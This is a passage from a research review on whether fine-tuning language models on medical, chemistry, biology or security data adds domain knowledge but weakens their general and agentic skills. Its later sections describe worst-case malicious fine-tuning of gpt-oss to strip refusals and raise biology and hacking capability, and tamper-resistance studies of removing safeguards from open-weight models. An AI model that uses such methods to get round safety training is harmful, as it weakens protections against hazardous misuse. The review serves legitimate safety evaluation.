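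Zhuo and colleagues have already done half of that experiment. They tested Qwen3-32B, the parent model of MiST-32B, and it solved 71 of 323 challenges. Anyone with the weights of MiST-32B could run it in the same software, with the same limits, and compare the results. If it solved only 50, the drop would probably not be due to chance, and the field would have its first clean case of a model gaining knowledge while its end-to-end performance fell.

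The harder collections would contribute little to such a test because Qwen3-32B solved only 11 of their 232 university and professional challenges. Almost any loss would have to appear among the 60 high-school challenges that it could already solve. A stronger parent model would make the test more informative and would also be closer to the models that evaluators now worry about.

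## Evidence from biology, chemistry and medical models

Nearly all the public evidence from biology and chemistry comes from models built for harmless purposes, such as answering medical exam questions or predicting whether a drug is toxic. The main exception is OpenAI's biology training of gpt-oss. Results from harmless models are still relevant to hazardous ones because the training methods are the same, and weight updates work the same way whether or not the facts being taught are dangerous. If training on medical articles makes a model worse at following instructions, training on virology articles could too.

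It is harder to predict from medical models how much knowledge a model would gain from fine-tuning on hazardous domains. General models have already been trained on a great deal of medical text, so more of it may add little. Developers may have filtered hazardous details out of the original training data, which would leave a model more to learn. Refusals are also less of a problem in medicine. Finally, answering an exam question is very different from carrying out months of laboratory work.

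### Medical models on exam questions

For several years, when a better open-weight model was released, someone usually trained a medical version of it, often on articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Developers typically reported that the medical version did better on medical questions. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. They compared seven medical language models with the exact models they came from on 13 sets of questions, with three worked examples in each prompt. The medical model was significantly better in 12.1 percent of the comparisons, significantly worse in 38.2 percent, and tied in 49.8 percent.

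Earlier comparisons often used a single prompt for every model. But a model's accuracy can change with trivial features of a prompt, such as how it labels the options, and the best format for one model is rarely the best for another. Suppose a medical model scores 70 percent with prompt A and 66 percent with prompt B, while its parent scores 65 percent with A and 70 percent with B. A developer who uses prompt A for both will report a five-point gain, although both models reach 70 percent with their best prompt. Jeong and colleagues avoided this problem by searching up to 110 combinations of format and worked examples for each model separately. They chose the best combination on one set of questions and measured accuracy on another.

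Jeong and colleagues also showed how much the usual practice can make a medical model look better than it is. In tests without worked examples, the medical models won 9.4 percent of the comparisons. The figure rose to 70.5 percent when the researchers chose the prompt to suit the medical model alone and counted any difference in accuracy as a win. Ignoring chance explains part of the rise, since two equally good models would then each win about half the time. But 70.5 percent is well above half, so the choice of prompt probably mattered too.

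Some medical models had apparently become worse at putting an answer in the required form, so many of their losses may have had little to do with medicine. In the main test, the models wrote out their answers, and only exact matches counted as correct. When Jeong and colleagues limited the models to an answer letter, significant losses fell from 38.2 to 14.7 percent of the comparisons, ties rose to 74.1 percent, and wins came to 11.2 percent. There was little sign of a positive ΔK under either grading method.

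One likely reason is that the parent models had already been trained on the same articles, since general training data often includes PubMed. The study is therefore good evidence that medical training often taught models little in 2023 and 2024, but much weaker evidence about fields whose literature was not in the parent model's training data.

### Clinical notes and summaries

An extended version of the study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025), also tested work closer to a doctor's. It compared ten medical models with the general models they were adapted from on questions about real clinical notes, such as whether a patient had asthma or what an abbreviation stood for. The medical models did significantly better in 26.7 percent of the comparisons and significantly worse in 56.7 percent. These questions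 depend more on reading a messy document than on recalling facts, so the result fits the idea that domain training weakens general skills. However, the notes test included three medical models that the researchers had left out of the exam comparison because they had trained on the exam questions. The higher rate of losses could partly reflect this different set of models.

In *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024) reported a larger decline. On case questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the medical model OpenBioLLM-8B scored 30.0 percent, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 64.3 percent. But according to Jeong and colleagues, OpenBioLLM-8B was built on Llama-3-8B, which had no chat training, so Meta's chat training could account for much of the gap.

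The 70-billion-parameter version, OpenBioLLM-70B, is more informative because the chat model that Dorfner and colleagues tested was its parent. The two models scored about the same on the case questions, with 74.1 percent for OpenBioLLM-70B and 74.6 percent for its parent. But when they had to read a clinical note and list the patient's current problems, OpenBioLLM-70B scored 17.7 out of 100 and its parent 29.1 on a measure of how well the medical concepts in the list matched a reference.

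That result is close to showing a model that looks as expert as its parent but does worse work. It doesn't fully match the hypothesis, because ΔK was about zero instead of positive, and writing one list is not an end-to-end task. Dorfner and colleagues also didn't search for the best prompt for each model, so a change in default style, like those CapTrack found after legal and medical training, might explain part of the gap.

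### Learning to sound like a doctor

In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) followed eight Qwen chat models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, throughout continued pretraining on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text. They then merged each trained model with its parent by interpolating between their weights. They tested the merged models on German versions of general benchmarks and reported no catastrophic forgetting.

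That conclusion applies only to the merged models. Before merging, seven of the eight had become worse at GSM8K, the set of grade-school math problems. The two largest Qwen3 models show the difference (all scores are percentages):

| Model | Version | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 71.2 | 64.1 |
| | After medical training | 57.9 | 65.9 |
| | Merged with the original | 72.2 | 66.0 |
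| Qwen3-8B | Original | 78.8 | 70.0 |
| | After medical training | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| | Merged with the original | 76.2 | 71.0 |

Medical training lowered Qwen3-4B's math score by 13.3 points, while its general knowledge score rose by 1.8. The pattern resembles what Padmanabhan and colleagues found after training on invented news, when math declined far more than some other skills. Merging reversed the loss in Qwen3-4B and about 60 percent of the loss in Qwen3-8B. It worked much better here than in the theorem prover, where no blend of the two models kept both skills, perhaps because the medical training was lighter.

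The eighth model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved instead, rising from 48.0 to 62.8 percent on math before merging. Medical knowledge is unlikely to explain the gain, but practice in German might, because the math problems were also in German. If so, better German could have masked some forgetting in the other models.

Doll and colleagues saved 18 versions of each model during training. They measured accuracy on medical multiple-choice questions and had another language model judge the trained model's written answers against its parent's. Ratings of the written answers reached 90 percent of their eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while multiple-choice accuracy took 3.5 billion. Ratings for clarity, helpfulness and engagement leveled off early, but those for factual accuracy kept rising with the multiple-choice scores, so the models seem to have learned the style of medical answers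 before they learned much medicine.

The difference in speed appeared in five of the six models whose curves were clear enough to compare, but it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is still a reason for caution when a judge model scores written answers about protocols or troubleshooting, because a tuned model could score higher than its parent mainly because it has picked up the field's vocabulary.

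On HealthBench, however, three of the four Qwen3 models scored below their parent models, even after merging. HealthBench consists of health conversations that a grader scores against criteria written by physicians, so style alone earns little credit. The test used only 180 prompts, most of them machine-translated, so small changes could be noise. Still, the result is a reason not to read "no catastrophic forgetting" too broadly, because all the general benchmarks except GSM8K were multiple choice.

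### Familiar and unfamiliar biology

Specialization can also make a model worse at new problems within its own field. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 100 models to reason about DNA, RNA and proteins. They tested each model on cases like those in its training data and on kinds of cases the data did not include. For example, they tested models trained to pick drug targets for four diseases on hepatoblastoma, a liver cancer not among the four.

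In the DNA task, a model has to work out how a genetic variant leads to disease through a chain of molecular interactions. On familiar interaction networks, the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from about 68 percent after one pass through the supervised fine-tuning data to about 90 percent after 16. On unfamiliar networks, its accuracy peaked at about 73 percent after two to four passes and fell to about 68 percent after 32. In the RNA experiments, accuracy on the unfamiliar disease fell roughly 18 points from its peak.

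An evaluator who keeps training until the score on familiar problems stops rising would therefore choose a model whose accuracy on new problems had already started to fall. This matters for a worst-case estimate because an attacker's problem may not resemble anything in the training set. Repeated training on the same examples seems to have been the main cause of the decline. When Fesser and colleagues gave the protein models more examples instead of more passes through the same ones, accuracy on unfamiliar species rose and then leveled off without a marked fall. Reinforcement learning after SFT also raised accuracy on unfamiliar DNA cases by about five points.

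These results support only part of the hypothesis. The models became worse than their earlier versions, but they may not be worse than the models they were fine-tuned from. Fesser and colleagues also tested only biology, so we can't tell from their curves whether general reasoning or tool use changed. A model might become worse at unfamiliar biology while keeping its ability to run software, or the reverse.

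### Chemistry and drug development

There is less evidence from chemistry. In *A Large Language Model for Chemistry and Retrosynthesis Predictions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used low-rank adapters to train Qwen2-72B-Instruct on about two million chemistry questions and answers. The resulting model, ECNU-ChemGPT, scored slightly higher than the original on GSM8K. The researchers conclude that chemistry training did not harm the model's general problem solving.

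GSM8K is a narrow basis for that conclusion, but the clinical study shows that domain training can damage this skill, so retaining it is some evidence. The gain in chemistry was also small. Accuracy on university-level questions rose from 79.17 to 83.33 percent. Both figures are multiples of one twenty-fourth, which suggests that the test had only 24 questions and the model got one more right after training. A model that learned little new chemistry may not have changed enough to forget much.

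ECNU-ChemGPT also provides no evidence of how chemistry training affects agentic skill, because its chemistry-trained chat model only answers questions. A separate, much smaller model plans how to synthesize molecules, and another routes each request to the appropriate model.

Google's TxGemma models show the trade-off more clearly. Wang, Schmidgall and colleagues (2025), in *TxGemma*, trained Gemma-2 models on 66 tasks from drug development, such as predicting whether a molecule is toxic or can enter the brain. They trained a prediction-only version on drug data alone and a conversational version on 30 percent drug data and 70 percent general instruction data. At 27 billion parameters, the original model scored 75.4 percent on MMLU, the conversational version 73.9 and the prediction-only version 53.6. Guessing would score 25 percent, so training on drug data alone removed more than two-fifths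 of the model's advantage over guessing.

In exchange for its general ability, the conversational version made weaker predictions. Its median score on the drug tasks was about 11 percent lower, in relative terms, than the prediction-only version's, but still about 30 percent higher than the original model's. Both versions trained on the same total number of tokens, so the conversational one trained on less than a third as much drug data. An attacker who could train the model for longer might therefore reduce the 11 percent gap, although more training could cause more forgetting.

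It's unclear how much knowledge the prediction-only version lost. The model didn't have to write out its answers, so trouble composing a reply can't explain the low score. About half of the training examples had only two possible answers, A and B, so the model might choose C and D too rarely on MMLU, which would explain some of the low score without any loss of knowledge. Wang and colleagues don't report how often it chose each letter. They do show that its conversation got worse when a prompt didn't follow the expected format, which would be a serious handicap in an agent.

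Google avoided that handicap with Agentic-Tx, a system in which the general model Gemini 2.5 Pro does the planning and can call TxGemma as one of 18 tools. On 235 difficult biology and chemistry questions, Agentic-Tx scored 20.1 percent and Gemini alone scored 17.9 percent, a difference of about five questions. TxGemma may have contributed little to that gain, because the tools also include web search. But the design matters for the hypothesis, because a specialized model that has lost its agentic skill can still supply predictions to a general model that has kept it.

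### A medical model that improved at both

MedGemma, another Google model, is the best counterexample to the hypothesis from these fields. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) compares the 27-billion-parameter version with the general Gemma 3 model of the same size on 415 simulated medical consultations from AgentClinic. The model plays a doctor, who has to question a patient played by another language model, order and interpret tests, and then make a diagnosis. This is much closer to an end-to-end task than an exam is.

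MedGemma did better than Gemma 3 in these consultations. It also scored 87.7 percent on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, while Gemma 3 scored 74.9 percent, though MedGemma used extra computation when answering. ΔK and ΔE were therefore both positive. Evidently, medical training doesn't have to make a model worse at medical work, at least when the developer has Google's resources.

The smaller, 4-billion-parameter versions of MedGemma and Gemma 3 both had trouble following AgentClinic's instructions. Since Gemma 3 had this trouble without MedGemma's medical training, the cause was more likely the models' small size than damage from that training.

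However, AgentClinic consists mostly of conversation, and an agent in a laboratory or hospital would also have to operate software, which seems harder. In *MedCTA* (2026), a test with 107 clinical tasks and five working tools, the best of 18 models achieved only 31.54 percent accuracy. MedGemma's success in consultations is therefore weak evidence about how medical training affects tool use.

### When a knowledge test includes tools

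The only comparison here that uses a hazardous-domain test shows that agentic skill can affect even a knowledge score. In *BioVeil MATRIX*, Provatas, Self and colleagues (2026) ran the biology and chemistry questions of WMDP, the proxy test for dangerous knowledge, on a biomedical model called Biomni-R0 and on Biomni-A1, an agent built around that model. Both used the same weights, but the agent could plan its work in steps and search the web.

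Biomni-R0 alone answered 74.6 percent of the questions correctly, and the agent answered 78.5 percent correctly. The agent correctly answered nearly half of the questions that the model had missed, or about 12 percent of the whole test. Since the total rose by only 3.9 points, the agent must also have missed about 8 percent of the test that the model alone had answered correctly, which is roughly one in nine of the model's correct answers. Luck probably explains some of these changes, but guessing among four options can't account for most of them.

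The extra correct answers don't show that the model knew more, because WMDP is public and a web search might turn up the relevant facts or even the questions. Provatas and colleagues changed planning and search together, so their comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

Both models need the same tools in a before-and-after test of fine-tuning, and the choice of tools can change the result. If domain training teaches a model new facts but makes it stop searching, it could score higher than the original model when both answer from memory and lower when both have a search engine, even on the same questions.

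## Fine-tuning tests run to find the worst case

Developers built most of the models described so far to be useful specialists. The most direct public test of how dangerous an attacker could make a model is OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in 2025. OpenAI ran the test to help decide whether to release the model, not to study forgetting, so it only partly shows whether such fine-tuning weakens a model's other skills.

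### How OpenAI trained the model

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build a model comparable to gpt-oss-120b from scratch but could train it much further. They started from a nearly finished version of the model and continued its training with the reinforcement learning methods that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models.

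They made three versions. They trained one only to comply with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero. They trained another to work on biology problems with a web browser, and also rewarded compliance. They trained the third, for security, on 264 capture-the-flag challenges in a terminal, again with a browser.

A large loss of general skill was unlikely from the start. The model had already been through RL on a broad range of tasks, so the extra training was mostly more of the same, and RL often changes a model less than SFT does. Wallace and colleagues expected targeted improvements rather than dramatic shifts in general ability.

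The test also left out continued pretraining, which is how a model would normally absorb a large body of new facts. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous material out of the original training data, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that putting such documents back might increase the danger more than RL alone. We can therefore infer little from their results about how training on a large collection of virology papers would affect a model's agentic skill.

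### What the before-and-after tests cover

The statement that training largely preserved the model's reasoning appears in the description of the method, without an accompanying score. OpenAI's gpt-oss model card omits the word "largely" and describes the training as preserving the model's reasoning behavior.

Wallace and colleagues claim, more specifically, that removing refusals can leave scores intact on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They add that this took some mild adjustment of the training settings, so less careful training might have lowered the scores. The claim covers only the version trained just to comply, not the biology and security versions, which had more training and so could have lost more of their general ability. GPQA also doesn't test agentic skill.

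Neither the paper nor its appendices report a general agentic test of the model before and after biology or security training. The abstract of the version Wallace and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026 doesn't mention one either. The closest is an appendix on AI self-improvement, which refers to the model card for tests of the original model and the compliance-only version on software engineering and AI research tasks. The card's discussion compares gpt-oss with other OpenAI models, but doesn't compare the two versions with each other. Wallace and colleagues thought a little extra training was unlikely to add much to these agentic abilities, so they did not fine-tune a model for self-improvement. They may well be right, but training could still reduce those abilities.

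Outside reviewers also focused on how to make the model more dangerous. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. By its count, OpenAI adopted five of the seven on eliciting more capability and two of the six on additional evaluations. METR did not try to assess the model's overall capabilities, because OpenAI had limited the review to catastrophic risk and to changes it could make within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account.

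One of METR's recommendations does help measure lost skill. METR asked OpenAI to report refusals before and after training, separately from failures of ability. OpenAI responded with charts that include the compliance-only version. That version is a much better baseline for the biology model than the released gpt-oss, which scored zero on one set of long biology questions because it refused them all.

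### Biology

The biology version improved substantially on many tests during training. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the model no longer refusing and to its use of a browser, so the biology material seems to have added less. If the model learned little new biology, its weights may not have changed enough to damage much else. A small loss of general ability in this test would then be poor evidence that more effective biology training also leaves that ability intact.

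The fine-tuned model answered written biology questions well but fell well short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after practice aimed at that skill. The gap probably existed before the biology training, though it seems to fit the hypothesis that fine-tuning weakens practical skill, since troubleshooting is closer to real work than recall is. OpenAI added the practice because early experiments showed that troubleshooting was already the model's weakest area relative to experts. OpenAI's o3, a stronger closed model, also scored below the experts.

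Another test used questions that scientists wrote about protocols they had used themselves. Both the original and the tuned gpt-oss beat the competing open-weight models by a statistically significant margin. A severe loss of general reasoning would probably have shown up in these results, but the test only involves short written answers, so it can't rule out a loss of skill in longer tasks.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, came closer to such work by including some agent-based tasks in its evaluation. OpenAI reports that the tuned model generally did better than DeepSeek's R1, another open-weight model, but was less reliable than o3. OpenAI's summary doesn't compare the tuned model with the original gpt-oss, so it's unclear whether fine-tuning made it more or less reliable.

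### Security

For security, Wallace and colleagues did run end-to-end tasks before and after training. The tuned model did slightly better than the original on professional capture-the-flag challenges, which they had kept out of its training. The difference was within the confidence interval, so ΔE may have been slightly positive, zero or slightly negative. Refusals can't have distorted the comparison, because the original model never refused these tasks. According to the model card, the tuned model scored 3 percentage points lower than o3.

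Wallace and colleagues used a separate set of challenges, Cybench, to decide when to stop training, which makes a loss harder to detect. This is sensible for an evaluator who wants the strongest model, and an attacker could do the same. But if longer training would have damaged the model's hacking ability, the researchers would have stopped before most of the damage occurred. The result therefore applies to training with a good stopping rule.

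The main score, pass@12, can also hide a drop in reliability because a model needs only one success in 12 attempts. Suppose the original model solves a challenge half the time and the tuned model only a quarter of the time. If attempts are independent, pass@12 falls by only about 3 points, from over 99.9 percent to 96.8 percent.

OpenAI also tested the models on five cyber ranges. Without hints, every model scored 0 percent, including the original gpt-oss and o3. These are the longest tasks in the study and would be the best place to look for lost agentic skill, but the original model already scored 0 percent, so fine-tuning could not lower the score.

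A version of the ranges with hints might have been more useful, because it gives the model a rough plan and leaves it to carry out the steps. OpenAI's paper reports that all models scored zero except when given hints, while its model card reports that no model solved any scenario even with them. The paper's results are for a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and the card's are for the released one, which might explain the difference.

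### Were the weaknesses there before?

Most of the failures Wallace and colleagues observed had little to do with security. The model misunderstood its tools' time limits, wasted time on slow commands, and had trouble formatting tool calls. It also made too little use of hints and abandoned promising approaches too soon, sometimes guessing at the answer instead. These failures are consistent with a loss of general skill, but also with the model never having been very good.

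Wallace and colleagues' account implies that the model had these weaknesses before fine-tuning. They argue that it had already been trained extensively as a general agent, so it is unsurprising that practice on security challenges added little. The scores are consistent with this, since the original model also failed every range without hints and did no better than the tuned one on the professional challenges. The fine-tuning consisted of long tasks in a terminal, which should exercise time management and tool use rather than weaken them.

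But a gain and a loss of similar size can also produce a result near zero. The security version might have learned some new attacks and become slightly less reliable at each step of carrying them out, which can be enough to cancel the benefit of the added knowledge. Instruction following, which a model needs to use hints, is also one of the skills that narrow training most often weakened in other studies.

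The model's browser use is also ambiguous evidence. Even after training with the browser, the model didn't try to browse in 74 percent of cases, much as the theorem prover stopped using its search tool. But browsing produced useful information only 4 percent of the time, so ignoring the browser may have been reasonable. It would indicate lost skill only if the original model had browsed more often and benefited from it.

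The first reading seems more likely, at least for a large loss. To rule out a moderate loss, OpenAI could count each kind of failure in both models' records on the same challenges, with the same time limits. If the original model misread time limits in 30 percent of its runs and the tuned model in 31 percent, the weakness would have existed before fine-tuning. If the original model did so in only 10 percent, fine-tuning would probably have made the weakness worse. The paper's account of the failures doesn't include this comparison.

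Success rates over different numbers of attempts would help too. To estimate how many tries the model would need to reach a given score, Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here k is the number of attempts, p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for an agent's tendency to keep failing in the same way. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and a lower value means that extra attempts help less. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75 percent on the professional challenges. Fitting the curve separately to the original and tuned models could show whether tuning made the model more knowledgeable but less reliable. If so, the tuned model would score lower on one attempt but overtake the original as the number of attempts grew.

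General agentic tests would be the most direct evidence. OpenAI reports that the released gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software problems, and 67.8 percent on Tau-Bench Retail, which tests tool calling in simulated customer service. Scores for the biology and security versions on the same tests are missing. A fair comparison would set them against the nearly finished model from which their training started, not the released one. OpenAI uses 477 of the SWE-bench problems, so a fall of seven or eight points on that test would be hard to attribute to chance.

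Repeating the whole test on a newer model could also tell us more. gpt-oss could not complete any cyber ranges before fine-tuning, so its score could not fall. A model that can complete some would show whether fine-tuning lowers the score. GLM-5.2 may be a suitable open-weight model, since it is only a few months behind the best closed models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

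### Copying a stronger model's successful runs

Wallace and colleagues also tried SFT for security. They had a precursor of o3 attempt some of the training challenges, kept only the successful runs, and trained gpt-oss to reproduce them. This did not improve its performance.

Zhuo and colleagues got a very different result when they trained Qwen3 models on successful hacking sessions. The difference may be due to how much training the models already had. A model that often gets stuck in loops can learn a lot from records of competent agents, but one that OpenAI has already trained extensively as an agent can learn much less from them.

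Another possible explanation is that gpt-oss did learn better hacking techniques but lost some skill by imitating a stronger model's way of working. Wallace and colleagues tried to reduce that problem by having gpt-oss reword each message before training on it. That didn't help either, but this is only mild evidence against the explanation, because the reworded runs still followed the stronger model's choice of steps. If gpt-oss would rarely have taken those steps, changing the words would not have brought the training data much closer to its own behavior.

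### General ability during an attack

A second source of evidence is research on protecting open-weight models, which tests how much fine-tuning a safeguard can withstand. Some of these studies also track general ability, because an attacker gains little from a broken model. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the tuned model complies with harmful requests and keeps its general capability, so a defense works if it prevents either one. The paper measures compliance by prediction error on harmful answers and capability by prediction error on general tasks. A model could keep a low prediction error and still be unreliable on a task that takes dozens of commands.

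Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, followed eleven small models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, through 500 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on biology. They tested each model before training and every 100 steps after that. Their safety score is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong, and their capability score is its average accuracy on MMLU and two other general question tests. They multiply the two at each step t and add up the results over the whole run:

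tamper resistance = ∫ safety(t) × capability(t) dt

This formula gives a model a worse tamper-resistance score if it becomes useless during an attack, whereas *A Few Steps Further* treats lost capability in the opposite way. The formula usefully penalizes safeguards that ruin a model for ordinary users. But damage that an attacker does to a private copy doesn't affect those users, and it may make the copy less dangerous. The separate capability curve is more informative about lost skill than the combined score.

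Those curves sometimes fell and then partly recovered while the attack continued. A general skill that returns during further training on biology was probably suppressed rather than erased. But each test had only 100 questions, so a single answer changes the score by one percentage point, and some of the dips and recoveries may be noise. Testing only at the end could still mislead an evaluator, because an attacker can save copies of the model throughout training and keep the best one.

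The most extreme result came from a Llama model with a safeguard called TAR, which developers train into a model by simulating attacks on it. Over the run, its capability score averaged 0.144 and its safety score averaged 0.917, meaning it answered only about 8 percent of the WMDP questions correctly. Guessing should yield about 25 percent, even for a model that lacked the knowledge, so this one was probably failing to give answers that the grader could read. The low capability score may also be due more to the safeguard than to the fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that TAR itself makes models less fluent and damages unrelated abilities.

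None of the TamperTest benchmarks requires tools or several turns of work. The same is true of much of the evidence from models that evaluators have only stripped of their safeguards. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters and found that dangerous capability rose more in the larger ones. They also measured the quality of the text that the stripped models write, which is useful only for detecting severe damage.

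### Three hundred million tokens

O'Brien and colleagues ran a much longer attack. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data with text about hazardous biology filtered out. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning far better than models protected by other methods.

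The main results and training curves from O'Brien and colleagues don't show how very long domain training affects general capabilities. The general scores in the main results are for models before the fine-tuning attack, and the curves that run through all 10,000 steps show only accuracy on WMDP biology questions. The abstract's phrase "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities" refers to the effect of filtering the original data. O'Brien and colleagues also never trained these models to follow instructions, so the models had little agentic skill to lose.

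One of their experiments gives some evidence that models can still find and use information in a prompt after an attack. They wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models the scientific abstract that contained each answer. With the abstract available, no combination of safeguards stopped the fine-tuned models from answering. An agent uses the same ability every time it reads the output of a command. The evidence is weak because the abstracts came from the same collection as the fine-tuning text, and the models may have remembered some of the answers. Repeating the experiment with documents from an unrelated field would show whether the models could still read and use new text.

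## Keeping general skill: data mixing and other training choices

The most common way to protect a model's general skill during domain training is to mix general material into the training set. Developers call this data mixing, or replay when the material comes from the model's earlier training. Continued training on old abilities should reduce how much the model forgets, but experiments on chat models have found that some general material doesn't help and may even make forgetting worse.

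### How mixing works

Suppose a developer is adapting a model to medical text. For each training example, the program picks general text with probability p and medical text otherwise. On average, the model then minimizes

L_mix = (1 − p) × L_domain + p × L_general

where L_domain and L_general are its prediction errors on the two kinds of text. At the start, the model has already learned the general text about as well as it can, so on average that text hardly moves the weights, and the medical text does most of the steering. If the weights drift to a point where the general error is higher, the general text starts to pull them back. Even a small p might therefore be enough.

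How much general text reduces domain learning depends on what it displaces. In a training run of 100 million tokens, a 1 percent share of general text leaves 99 million for medicine, and a 50 percent share leaves 50 million. If the developer has only 5 million tokens of medical text, the model will still train on all of it about ten times at the larger share, and the lost repetitions may not matter. If the developer has 100 million tokens, half will go unused. In Google's TxGemma, a 70 percent share of general text lowered scores on drug tasks by about 11 percent.

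### One percent of the original training data

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how little general text is enough to limit forgetting. They trained five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on web text. In each of 1,500 runs, they continued training one of these models on one of 12 other kinds of text, such as emails, computer code or medical abstracts. The runs used 300,000 to 30 million tokens of domain text, and the original web text made up 0 to 5 percent of the training mix. From each run they kept the version that best predicted unseen domain text, and they measured forgetting as the rise in its error on web text.

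A share of 1 percent prevented most of the forgetting. This formula predicted the error on web text after training to within about half a percent:

L_after = L_before + A × D^β ÷ ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

D is the number of domain tokens, N is the number of parameters, and A, B, E, α and β are positive constants that differ between domains. More domain text means more forgetting, while a larger model or a larger share of web text means less. In the formula, injecting web text has the same effect as making the model 1 + B × p times larger. The constants show how much a 1 percent share shrinks the middle term:

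| Domain | B | α | Middle term shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 9,135 | 0.74 | 28 |
| Code from GitHub | 1,512 | 0.61 | 5.5 |
| Medical abstracts | 523 | 0.78 | 4.2 |
| Wikipedia | 287 | 0.53 | 2.0 |

For the smallest model trained on 30 million tokens of medical abstracts, the formula gives a rise in error of about 0.35 without web text and 0.13 with 1 percent web text. For the largest model, the rise is only about 0.08 without web text and 0.06 with 1 percent. Nearly all of that 0.06 is the constant E, which Bethune and colleagues attribute to the learning rate and would expect even if the model trained only on web text.

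Mixing in web text barely reduced how well the model learned the domain. With a small collection of emails, it even improved predictions of unseen emails, probably because it discouraged the model from memorizing the training emails. In one run, the model had read only about 600,000 tokens of web text when it reached its best domain score. The effect on domain learning was small partly because the domain datasets were small, so the web text mostly replaced repeated passes over the same data.

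These results may not carry over to agents. The models were small and had no chat training, and error on web text is a poor measure of whether a model can call tools. Padmanabhan and colleagues argued that domain training moves a chat model back toward its pretrained state. If so, mixing in web text would do little to prevent this, because it resembles pretraining data and contains few tool calls. Most developers also keep their pretraining data private, so outsiders usually can't replay it.

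### General data in two working models

Ovadia and colleagues included 50,000 general instruction examples from a public collection in the first stage of MiST's security training and used the rest of the collection in the SFT stage that followed. MiST-32B kept nearly all of its parent model's score on instruction following, and they hypothesize that the general data was the reason. They had also rewritten the security sources into explanations and question-answer pairs, which could have helped.

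*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes adapting NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super to the Welsh language, British culture and work in a terminal. Some of the replay data came from NVIDIA's own post-training data, and the unmodified Nemotron generated the rest. Replay made up about 22 percent of the examples but less than 10 percent of the tokens, because records of terminal work are so long. A share given in examples can therefore be misleading.

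Jupiter-N gained new skills without losing the old ones that Drayson tested. It completed 29 of 55 terminal tasks, compared with 24 for Nemotron, and its score on a small Welsh science test rose from 54 to 72 percent. With reasoning switched on, its IFEval score stayed at 90.2 percent, and its accuracy on grade-school math was 94.0 percent, up from 93.6. But Drayson also trained it with low-rank adapters, which limit how much a model can change, so we can't tell from the final scores how much replay helped preserve the old skills.

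Pilot runs on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron come closer to isolating the effect (all scores are percentages):

| Version | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.7 | 85.8 |
| Trained without replay | 86.1 | 81.7 |
| Trained with replay | 88.2 | 81.1 |

Replay recovered most of the loss in instruction following but none of the loss in math. The difference in instruction following is only about 11 prompts. The self-written replay data came from chat and instruction-following prompts, so it may have protected only the skills those prompts exercised. Drayson cautions that other training settings also changed between runs.

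Later pilots also show that replay can be too weak to preserve instruction following. With reasoning switched off, the original 4-billion-parameter model scored 83.7 percent on IFEval, a test of that skill. A version trained with replay and translated Welsh conversations scored 76.9 percent, though it kept its math skill. Drayson responded by adding more instruction-following data to the final mix.

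### When general data fails to help

The best-controlled test of replay found no reliable benefit. Thede and colleagues used an even mix of legal and general examples in their main SFT experiments, then trained mid-sized Qwen, Llama and Gemma models again without the general examples, keeping the training budget the same. Including the general data reduced forgetting for some abilities and increased it for others. Forgetting increased most often in default behavior and in how reliably the models carried out instructions, which includes most of what an agent needs.

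They also replaced the legal mix entirely with Tulu 3, a large public collection of general training data. The models then kept to output formats more reliably but lost slightly more in instruction following, math and reasoning. Thede and colleagues conclude that changing the data alone doesn't reliably prevent forgetting.

Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested eight public collections of general data by fine-tuning Llama-3-70B-Instruct on mixes of 17 percent medical and 83 percent general examples. With every collection, the fine-tuned model's average score on four general tests was lower than the original model's.

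They then built a collection that resembled Llama's own chat training. They gave the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, so that it wrote a request of the kind it had learned to expect. After collecting 100,000 such requests, they had Llama and two other strong models write three answers each and kept the answer that the three models rated highest. In a simpler version, Llama wrote a single answer to each request. The table shows some of the results (all scores are percentages):

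| General data | Hard math | IFEval | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no further training | 23.3 | 81.0 | 39.0 |
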